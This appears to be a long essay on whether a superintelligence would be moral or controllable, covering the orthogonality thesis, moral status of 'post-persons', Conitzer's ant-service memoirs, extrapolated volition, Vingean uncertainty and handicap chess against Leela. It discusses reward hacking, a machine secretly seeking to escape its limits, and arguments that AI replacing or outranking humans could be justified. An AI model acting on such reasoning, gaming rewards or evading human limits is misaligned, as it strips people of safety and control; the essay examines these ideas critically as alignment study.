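There is less disagreement about whether a superintelligence would understand human morality. Thorstad, who doubts the case for catastrophe, says nobody should assume without argument that its understanding would be primitive. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis but accepts that such a machine might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do.

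A machine could know what humans believe about morality without knowing which moral claims are true. Reasoning can make a set of moral views consistent without making it correct, so a mind that started from strange assumptions might reach strange but consistent conclusions. Moral theories are also hard to test. If a machine valued only counting grains of sand and its views were perfectly consistent, no experiment would show it that it was mistaken.

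### A machine that knows and does not care

Could a superintelligence write the best papers on ethics anyone has read, explaining why killing people is wrong and answering every objection, and then kill everyone to make paperclips?

Dung thinks a superintelligent machine could know what is right without acting on it. For example, if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it could work out that becoming good would be right, but it would have no motive to change, because a good machine would make fewer paperclips.

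Moral realism alone does not rule this machine out, because a moral truth can exist without motivating anyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström has considered combining realism with the claim that people can know moral truths and with moral internalism, the claim that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together, the three claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what was right and want to do it.

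Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real share is probably lower.

Even if both views are true, they may not protect humans. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Its defenders know that some people, perhaps including some psychopaths, can talk expertly about right and wrong and feel no pull to act on it, but they say these people are only using moral words, not making moral judgements. They would have to say the same about the machine, and that would not stop it from turning everyone into paperclips. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people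 who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

A realist could reply that intelligence and moral sense may be hard to separate in practice. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features may depend on each other. Dung's plain summary, also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions a similar observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

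All of those scientists were human, so we can't use their example to separate the effect of intelligence from that of ordinary human feeling. Most of them presumably also ate meat, so if intelligence made them more concerned about other people, it increased their concern for pigs much less.

People do sometimes change what they want after thinking about it, and Dung has two answers to this. The first is that people don't revise basic drives, such as the drive to eat or breathe, and these may be closer to a machine's final goals. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers have starved to death for a principle, though they may have felt hungry throughout.

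Training can set an AI system's goals separately from its abilities. In reinforcement learning, developers can specify almost any reward, and the system learns to get more of it. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead became very good at going round in circles collecting points. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If only some rewards worked, the goals that a superintelligence could have might be limited.

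The realist's hope therefore seems to depend on a machine that already wants to be good, or at least wants its goals to be justified. People who change their lives after reading philosophy usually had some such wish already. Developers might be able to train a machine to have this wish, but then the training would protect people, and greater intelligence would only help the machine act on what it had learned. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett reject what they see as an unspoken assumption that better performance makes AI systems more moral.

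Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks machines might arrive at human morality on their own, either because moral truths exist or because evolution tends to produce the same norms in different kinds of agent. But she doesn't expect this to happen while people control machines by threatening to modify or delete them. She asks readers to imagine waking up to find that their designers will destroy them unless they adopt the designers' values. Her main reaction would be mistrust, and she thinks autonomous machines would not keep norms that people had used to suppress them.

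Sekatskaya's objection is more convincing for evolved norms than for moral truths. Norms of fair dealing tend to survive when both sides benefit, and a machine under threat might see no benefit. But a moral truth remains true even when the person citing it is making threats, so a machine moved by moral truth would still have reason to follow it. Her objection also starts from a human reaction to threats, which a machine need not share.

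### Moral truth might not favour humans

Conitzer thinks that moral realists may feel more comfortable entrusting themselves to a superintelligence, since it would be more likely than they are to work out what is right. But he warns that the right thing could turn out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. He asks whether people would be willing to let that happen.

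Some serious moral theories could favour replacing humans. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness. If energy were scarce and a machine could run an equally happy digital mind on one watt, the 100 watts that keep one person alive would support a hundred such minds, and the theory would favour running them over keeping the person alive. The one-watt figure is invented, but any figure well below 100 would lead to much the same conclusion. Other theories forbid killing people to increase total happiness, and nobody knows which theory a superintelligence would accept.

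Müller and Cannon say that if ending the human species were the most ethical course, we should probably not call it a risk. Dung says that people probably ought not to resist it. This view may be consistent for a realist, but it would be hard to act on. People could not easily tell a machine that had found the moral truth from one that was mistaken or lying, especially if they could not follow its reasoning.

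### Whether greater minds would outrank humans

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and many philosophers think moral status comes in different levels. Most people would save a person from a burning building before a cat, and a cat before a rock. If people outrank cats because they reason better, then a mind that reasons much better than people might outrank people.

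Philosophers have discussed this mostly in terms of humans who enhance themselves with biotechnology or implants. They call beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people "post-persons". According to *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, nearly everyone in the debate agrees that giving an animal the mental capacities of a person would raise its status, but they disagree about whether a person's status could rise further.

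The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that greater intelligence could give a being a higher moral status than a person's, as Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. Buchanan thinks of a person as a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for its own actions. Once a being can do these things, being better at them doesn't raise its moral status, so a brilliant judge has no more right to life than someone who finds it hard to make decisions. On this view, a superintelligence could at most be another person.

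Agar replies that there could be another threshold higher up. A language school might divide its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Small differences between intermediate students don't affect which class they are in, but one who improves enough will move up. Humans might likewise all be in the same moral class, which would explain why they are equals, and there could still be a class above them.

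A post-person might be entitled to stronger protection against being sacrificed than a person has. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, argues that people's protection is very strong but not absolute. For example, it might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If saving some number of innocent people would justify sacrificing one innocent person, it might take a larger number to justify sacrificing a post-person.

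Buchanan also points out that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the higher status. Agar thinks we should expect this. If the qualification were a way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it would already have it, just as anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof. He therefore argues from the pattern that rocks have no moral status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Since there seems to be no limit to how much reasoning can improve, he thinks there is probably a fourth, higher level.

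Agar calls this argument moderately strong, but it seems weaker than that. A sheep matters more than a rock because things can go well or badly for the sheep. A person, unlike a sheep, can give reasons and ask for them. In both cases the higher being can do something the lower one can't do at all, so the pattern is poor evidence about a being that only does more of what people already do. It would be better evidence if superintelligence brought a completely new capacity, but we can't say what that would be.

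Another problem is that people drew up this ranking and put themselves at the top. Agar thinks people should defer to much cleverer beings' sincere judgements about moral status, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But a superintelligence, unlike the mathematicians, might gain a great deal if people believed they ranked below it.

Buchanan's approach bases moral status on the respect persons deserve. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that even this approach commits anyone who accepts it to giving radically enhanced persons a higher status.

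Agar does not welcome this, because he expects people to suffer even though he assumes post-persons would treat them exactly as they deserved. Humans perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and post-persons might be entitled to do the same to humans. Doing this to a person is wrong now, perhaps because people can reason, or perhaps because no one involved has a higher status. Only the first reason would still hold after post-persons arrived. Agar favours the second, because people already think it acceptable to sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

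Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, since nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would come before everyone else's. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disagrees that creating them would be wrong. Agar doubts that people would get much compensation for the harm. By comparison, monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey for it before a human patient.

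The two views disagree about whether a superhuman machine could justifiably treat humans as humans treat butterflies. If moral status rises with mental capacity, people may justifiably build a road through a meadow because a butterfly has very little status compared with a driver. A machine whose mental capacity was as far above ours as ours is above a butterfly's could then do the same to people without doing wrong. If Buchanan is right, the comparison fails because humans are persons and butterflies aren't, and a machine's arrival would not change that.

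Other philosophers put the threshold for moral status at sentience, the capacity to feel. On this view, butterflies matter if they can feel, which is uncertain, and people who destroy their meadows may be acting wrongly. If so, how people treat butterflies is a poor guide to how a morally good machine would treat people. A machine that felt nothing would have no moral status, so it could not outrank anyone, however intelligent it was.

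But even if no mind can outrank a human, the combined interests of trillions of sentient machines could outweigh those of eight billion people. A threshold would rule out sacrificing people for the machines only if it also gave people rights that held however many machines stood to benefit.

### Concern learned from human writing

Even if intelligence does not produce moral concern, a machine might learn it from people, as Heylighen thinks language models already do. If asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong", because people usually do. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, since they look for answers that are both correct and acceptable.

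The example is better evidence of what a model knows than of what it cares about. Dung's imagined machine, which writes brilliant papers on ethics and then kills everyone, would complete the sentence the same way.

Most human authors condemn killing people but accept killing animals, and their writing includes recipes for roast lamb and advice on getting rid of ants. A machine could explain this pattern by concluding that humans matter, that anyone who can reason matters, or that the most intelligent beings matter most. All three rules fit most of what people have written, because humans have always been the most intelligent beings. The rules would conflict once a machine was more intelligent than humans.

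Agar's question about why people may not experiment on each other raises the same uncertainty. A machine would not necessarily resolve it by reading more, though some kinds of writing would help. Campaigners against cruelty to animals argue that the strong should not do as they like with the weak, and science fiction authors who imagine alien invasions nearly always side with the humans. But these are a small part of what people have written, and a machine might draw the wrong lesson from the rest.

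### Hinton's maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI systems. He argued that trying to keep them submissive would not work, because they would be much cleverer than people and would find ways around any restriction. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to engineer such instincts. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also spoke there, disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

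His proposal has an advantage over waiting for a machine to discover morality. If the machine cared about people as a final goal, it would try to keep that goal, as a mother would refuse a pill that would stop her from loving her child.

Instincts can go wrong, however. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's begging call sounds like a whole nest of young warblers. Similarly, a machine trained to respond to signs of human happiness might prefer something that produced those signs more strongly than people did. Maternal care is also narrow. A lioness looks after her cubs by killing other animals, including their young, so a machine with maternal instincts would protect humans only if it directed those instincts at them rather than at copies of itself.

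Even a machine that loved humans might not let them run their own lives. Human mothers expect their children to grow up and make their own decisions. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so it might always treat them like small children. They might be safe and even happy, but they would have permanently lost power over their own future. To avoid this, the machine would have to care about people's independence as well as their welfare, and a mother's instinct to protect her baby doesn't include much respect for the baby's decisions.

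### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some people who work on AI think it might not matter much if machines replaced humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone, and said it was "kind of arrogant" to think the human form should last for ever. The *New York Times* reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once told Elon Musk that different kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

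Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, that they care about minds of all kinds, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like human ones. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they expect one built in a hurry to create very little of value. It might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other conscious beings living well, and it might use up the resources that more interesting civilisations would have needed.

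Soares illustrates this with a story about a machine that kills everyone, destroys alien civilisations, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two puppets speak the same lines, so the shows are complex, but nobody is there to watch them. The machine has no feelings and long ago took itself apart to save resources.

The story is a good reply to Page, because a machine could win a competition for resources without having anything that makes a life worth living. It is a weaker reply to someone who expects machines to inherit much from human writing, since such machines might be conscious, curious and kind to one another. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this, mostly for the same reasons they think developers won't get the goals they train for. If they are wrong about that, a future without humans could contain a lot of value.

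That still wouldn't make it acceptable to kill everyone alive today. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them and perhaps do better than they did, but they don't expect their children to murder them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can hope for strange and wonderful new minds without giving up their own lives, by waiting until they know how to build minds that would share the universe with them. Anyone who wants humans replaced sooner would have to explain what is gained by not waiting.

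## Whether human wishes could guide a system that wanted to serve them

Even if developers built a superintelligence that wanted only to do what people want, it would still have to find out what that is. Someone who asks for a cup of tea has a clear enough wish, but the machine might have options that no human has thought of or could think of, and people have no wishes about those.

Nobody can give an example of an option that no human has thought of, because describing it would require thinking of it. Conitzer avoids this problem by making humans the more intelligent party. In his chapter, humans have somehow come to serve ants and write short memoirs about it, so the reader can see what the ants are missing.

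He assumes that the arrangement is technically possible and asks only whether it would be good. In his scenario, humans must do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, not what humans think is good for ants. The ants also keep the brains they have, under a rule he calls "no cyborgs and no biohacking", so the humans can't solve the problem by making the ants cleverer.

### Serving the ants

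In the first memoir, humans help ants only with tasks the ants already understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. Then the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans have never studied the world, so they don't know what disease is, and they go on building bridges while the colonies collapse. A machine that did only the jobs people already know how to describe would fail them in the same way.

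The second memoir considers rewarding humans for results. Killing an anteater gives them deep satisfaction, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the ant colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters do any harm. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and the boat-racing program that went round in circles for points is a harmless example. Conitzer adds that in most such stories, such as the one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, people could have seen the trouble coming. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards.

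But the humans on the anteater farms mainly want the thrill of the kill, not to serve ants. Anyone who put the ants first would know that the ants would object to the farms, even if they couldn't understand what a farm was. The memoir is therefore mostly a warning about failing to make a machine care. The others are more troubling here, because humans who cared a great deal could still fail in the same ways.

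In the third memoir, the humans may study whatever they like in their free time, but their work for the ants stays the same. When a deadly fungus arrives, they soon identify it but do nothing about it. The colonies collapse, and the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for research. A machine might behave this way if developers trained it to copy examples of helpful behaviour, or forbade it to act on theories that people couldn't understand.

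The humans in the fourth memoir are only allowed to give advice. Conitzer has in mind proposals such as "Scientist AI", from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which a system answers questions but does not act in the world. The humans eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, although some ants get eaten even when they know where the predator is. The humans cannot explain infection to the ants.

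In the fifth, the humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony and keep the others from following. An antifungal drug might have saved all the ants, but the rules exclude it because it is far beyond what an ant could understand. People who insisted on approving each of a machine's actions could lose a cure for the same reason. Conitzer suspects that even this rule has loopholes, since the humans could steer healthy ants towards an anteater so as to be present when it kills them.

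The sixth memoir lifts nearly all of these limits but protects a few "sacred" concepts that the humans may not alter, including the Ant Hill. The humans fill Mars with laboratories, spread to other planets and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun ages, all to protect the ants. The ants stay where they are forever. They might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but the rules don't allow it. A sacred concept may also refer to something that doesn't exist. If people told a machine never to upset the ghosts of their ancestors, it would have to decide what to do when it found that there were none.

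### The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences

A lowly ant spaceship engineer narrates the last memoir. Humans have set up a Council to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The Council long ago gave up asking the ants directly, and now argues about how to interpret their behaviour. After some controversy, it has decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly.

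The Council resembles real proposals for machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from human behavior. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an especially ambitious plan for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, wherever the resulting wishes agreed.

In Yudkowsky's easy case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Working out that Fred would want box B takes only one extra fact, and Fred would agree as soon as he heard it. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance. At a long distance, a person's present self would find the wish worked out for them incomprehensible, not just annoying or wrong. Yudkowsky also worries about "spread", where the same person could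 develop in many different directions.

To find out what an ant would want if it understood relativity, the Council has to imagine a creature very different from a real ant, with something like language, numbers and a much bigger brain. There are many ways to add these. An ant with human curiosity might want to see the stars, while one with a human fondness for home might never want to leave the nest. Nothing about a real ant determines which of them the Council should consult, so it has to rely on its own idea of what a wise ant would be like.

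Conitzer suggests that the Council might give up on following the ants' wishes and instead maximise their pleasure minus their pain. But that would be the Council's own conclusion about what is good for ants, even if all its members had sincerely tried to follow the ants' wishes. If there are moral facts, the Council might reach the right conclusion, but the ants would have had no part in reaching it.

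Wishes can still rule out some outcomes when extrapolated far beyond what the wisher knows. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems, but he would still not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Similarly, nearly every version of the ant that the Council could imagine, however clever, would object to being eaten, though the versions would disagree about spaceships.

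Yudkowsky wanted his AI to be cautious about concluding that people would say "yes" to a change, and to listen carefully for a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. That might not be a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He soon had doubts about building this rule in from the start, because it might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

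### "Philosophy-complete"

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". He borrows "complete" from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and solving it would give a solution to all the others. Aligning a superintelligence really well would then mean resolving every sensible question in philosophy, including whether moral facts exist and whether anyone can know from the outside what it is like to be someone else. A machine might understand the human brain perfectly and still not know what grief feels like, just as a colour scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room would not know what it is like to see red.

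In computer science the label requires a proof, but Conitzer shows only that several philosophical questions bear on alignment. People also help each other without answering those questions. A nurse can relieve a patient's pain without a theory of consciousness, although it probably helps that she has felt pain herself.

Conitzer doesn't think the label makes the task hopeless. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a large number of cities, but delivery companies find good routes every day. He hopes people can find similarly good answers about alignment, perhaps with help from AI that is not yet superhuman, or by taking a long time to reflect. But people might not know whether their approximate answer was good enough, because nobody can measure how far a moral theory is from the truth. With routes, a mathematician can often prove that one is no more than,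 say, 2% longer than the shortest possible.

### If the gap stays small

All seven memoirs assume an insect gap. Conitzer accepts that people could still contribute to decisions if it were only an expert gap.

A recent mathematical proof gives some idea of how a superhuman system's explanations to humans might go. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge published it only as code for the proof checker Lean, and two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no human has read all 17 million lines,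 and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give humans insight, and that the AI proofs so far have not. But the obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof seems to be its length, not alien ideas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Alpöge has admitted that he made no effort to keep it short, and he guesses that most of it is unnecessary. Mathematicians may therefore be able to produce a version that people can understand. The mathematician Terence Tao has urged his colleagues to spend less effort on being first to prove things and more on digesting proofs.

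Suppose a machine offers to release an engineered virus that would make everyone immune to all infectious diseases. Anyone can understand the offer, but the argument that the virus is safe fills 60,000 pages. People might reasonably accept the offer without reading the argument, as patients accept a general anaesthetic even though doctors don't fully understand how it works. But they would want another machine to check the argument first.

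Checking is easier in mathematics than it would be for the virus. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state, so mathematicians know exactly what Lean confirmed. Nobody could list everything that a virus must not do, even in a long book. The virus could meet every requirement on the list and might still cause a disaster that nobody had thought to include. So even when the gap is small enough for explanation, people would have to know what to ask.

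### Deutsch: people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be to humans as humans are to ants. He discusses the comparison in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and explains his reasoning at greater length in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), a conversation with the writer Sam Harris.

Deutsch starts from the idea that explanations consist of information, and that physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which Alan Turing described. Any universal computer can do whatever any other can, if it has the right program and enough memory and time. Human brains are universal in this sense, so a superintelligence could differ from people only in its knowledge, speed and memory. People have been extending their speed and memory for thousands of years, first with language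 and writing, then with computers, and Deutsch expects brain implants to extend them further. A chicken can't learn quantum computing because it has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch writes that claiming only superhumans could explain some part of reality is no better than appealing to the supernatural. This doesn't seem to follow, because a fact can have a natural explanation that is too long or complicated for a particular brain to hold.

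Readers who discussed the passage objected that computing something is different from understanding it. One said that with an endless notebook and unlimited time, he could probably work out a gigantic number by following the rules without understanding what the answer meant. Another could imagine teaching his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic, but the child would have no idea why he was doing it. This reader thought that with a better brain he might come to understand anything, but that he still couldn't go back and explain it to his present self.

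Conitzer rules out implants from the start. This matters because if people needed new brains to understand a choice, the machine would learn what the new people wanted. There might be many ways to design the implants, and people would have to choose one before they could understand where it led. They would be in much the same position as the ants waiting for the Council to decide which kind of clever ant to consult.

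Harris's main objection was that a mind thinking a million times faster than people would get through about 20,000 years of thought in a week. Deutsch replied that before it was 20,000 years ahead it would have been one year ahead, and that people could use the same technology to keep up. Harris asked what would happen if implants turned out to be harder to invent than superintelligence. Deutsch thought this was a bit implausible.

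Even so, Deutsch has found an important difference between people and ants. Ants can't ask what a word means or invent a new one. Scientists established only in the later nineteenth century that germs cause disease, and schools now teach this to children. The fungus in the memoirs is therefore a poor model for anything people could learn about in time.

Suppose a machine offers to end death by moving everyone's mind into a new kind of body, and people would need forty years of study to understand what living in one would be like. If Deutsch is right, they could learn this. But about 60 million people die every year, so 2.4 billion would die in those forty years at the present rate. People would not yet understand the offer when they had to decide whether to wait. Volunteers could study the offer, or even try it, but most people wouldn't understand the volunteers' reports and would have to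 trust them.

Many people might never take the lessons. Deutsch told Patel about an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but will never want to enough to do so. His argument shows at most that people could understand a superintelligence's choices, not that they would understand in time to make those choices themselves.

### Settling for a limited service

Conitzer suggests that some of his scenarios may not be so bad, and that perhaps people could settle for one of them. A machine that only gave advice, or used only methods people understood, might still cure many diseases and make everyone much richer.

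The death of the colonies makes these limits look worse than they are. Real ants have survived for more than a hundred million years without anyone making antifungal drugs for them. Humans have lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping humans out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99<sup>3000</sup>, which is less than one in a trillion. This evidence is somewhat weaker because only survivors can do the calculation, but natural dangers that could end humanity are probably rare. With a limited machine, people would mostly be giving up extra benefits, not protection they need to survive.

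After many years of good service, the machine might report a danger that it can't explain and ask permission to build something near the Sun whose purpose nobody can understand. If people refuse, the danger may kill them. If they agree, they give up the limit that was keeping them safe, and a machine that secretly wanted to escape its limits could make exactly the same request.

The limit could protect people only if they decided in advance to refuse such requests, knowing that one of them might be honest. This could be a good choice if natural disasters were the only danger. It would be a worse choice if other groups were building machines without limits, because those machines could create dangers that nobody has survived before.

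### Being cared for and having a say

Conitzer's ants would have more control over their future in some memoirs than in others. When the humans may act only in ways that ants recognise, the colonies die. Under the Council, the ants may flourish among the stars, but they decide nothing. Their welfare, or how well their lives go, is therefore different from having a say, which means having some power over what happens, including the power to refuse.

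Yudkowsky mentions the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people's lives and keep them from pain or distress but disregard their liberty. He counts this outcome as the loss of humanity's future. A machine with a mother's love for humans might produce a similar one.

In November 2026, heads of AI companies publicly debated whether people should eventually hand decisions to superintelligent machines. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Dario Amodei denied wanting a handover. He wrote that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO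 warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Letting people vote on the machine's plans would not be enough to give them a say if the machine chose the order of the votes. Suppose it offers three plans for the planet. A third of voters rank them A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If they vote on two plans at a time, the order decides which plan wins. To get plan A, the machine puts B against C first. B wins, and then loses to A. The machine could get either of the other plans by changing the order, even if everyone voted freely and nobody lied.

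The machine would also have picked these three plans, perhaps from millions. People would have more of a say if they could reject the whole list and undo a plan they came to regret. They could do this without understanding everything the machine knew, by comparing any new arrangement with the life they had before. But they would sometimes reject a plan they would have loved, and some plans couldn't be undone.

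## What can be predicted about a mind more intelligent than one's own

People deciding whether to trust a superintelligence would want to know what it was going to do. Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind early, as a science-fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with a computer-boosted mind, and the obvious sequel was about the first human with one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, quotes Vinge's account of trying something similar. The editor John Campbell wrote back: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that other science-fiction writers had come up against "an opaque wall across the future".

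Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could always foresee Deep Blue's next move could have done just as well against Kasparov by playing the same moves, and hardly anyone can play that well. Similarly, an author can tell readers that a character is a genius but still has to think of the genius's ideas. The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because a person who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly and no machine can do better.

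As one reader of the page objected, a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so someone working through one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Another computer running the same program could easily make the prediction, and anyone using that computer could also play chess as well as Deep Blue. The principle therefore limits what a weaker mind can foresee on its own and in time to be useful.

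### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but fairly sure of the result it will reach. As Deep Blue gets better at chess, its opponent is less able to predict its next move but can be more confident that he will lose.

Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of confidence can be. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of:

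1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so equal players each expect to score 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects about 0.76, and one rated 800 points higher expects about 0.99. With the 800-point gap, the weaker player expects to score about one point in a hundred games.

If the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, the chance of guessing forty in a row is 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. The weaker player can be 99% sure how the game will end and still have almost no chance of predicting all the moves that lead there.

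The 99% comes from the ratings, which summarise many earlier games, and not from any insight into the moves. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligences, and there is no agreed way to score the future of humanity. The example shows that someone can be confident about a result without knowing the steps that lead to it, but anyone who claims such confidence about AI needs other grounds for it.

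Vingean uncertainty is different from uncertainty about something random. Arbital describes a thought experiment in which a chess player estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and those probabilities are used to build RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to them. At every turn, his forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but he should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably found something he missed, and he should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

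Seeing how a system works is not always enough to predict what it will do, or always necessary. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rules by which it chose its moves, but they couldn't say what the moves would be. Anyone who can read a postcode can predict the answer of a neural network that reads postcodes on envelopes, even if the network is completely opaque. If researchers learned to look inside AI systems, they might find out what a system was aiming at and still be unable to tell what it would do next.

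### How much of a head start is enough

People would start with advantages over a superintelligence. There would be eight billion of them, and they would own the factories and power stations. Handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, gives a rough idea of how far such advantages can make up for a gap in skill.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program far stronger than any human. In March 2024 it played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights, and Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a version that its developers had trained for handicap games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players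 of fast chess, lost one blitz match 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and another 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook.

Leela was already much better than people at chess in March 2024. That year it mostly improved at playing humans when it started with fewer pieces. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that charts thousands of these games, it trained against networks that imitate human players. Normal chess programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. On that assumption, a program playing without a knight has little chance of winning. A program trained against imitations of human players can steer people towards positions where they tend to make mistakes.

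By 2026 the chess program Leela could give up its queen for a knight and still beat nearly everyone at blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over thirty games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

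Having time to think helps people a great deal. At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, strong club players and masters had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds per move, while Leela played at its usual blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating lead of about 155 points. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at about 2321. With the same handicap in blitz, it had performed at 2909 against some of the best players in the world.

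That is a difference of nearly 600 points, about a hundred more than chess players usually assume between slow and fast games. People facing a machine that thought thousands of times faster than they did would always be in the position of blitz players. Even with plenty of time, the humans in Jerusalem could not make many mistakes and still win. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with more than 90%.

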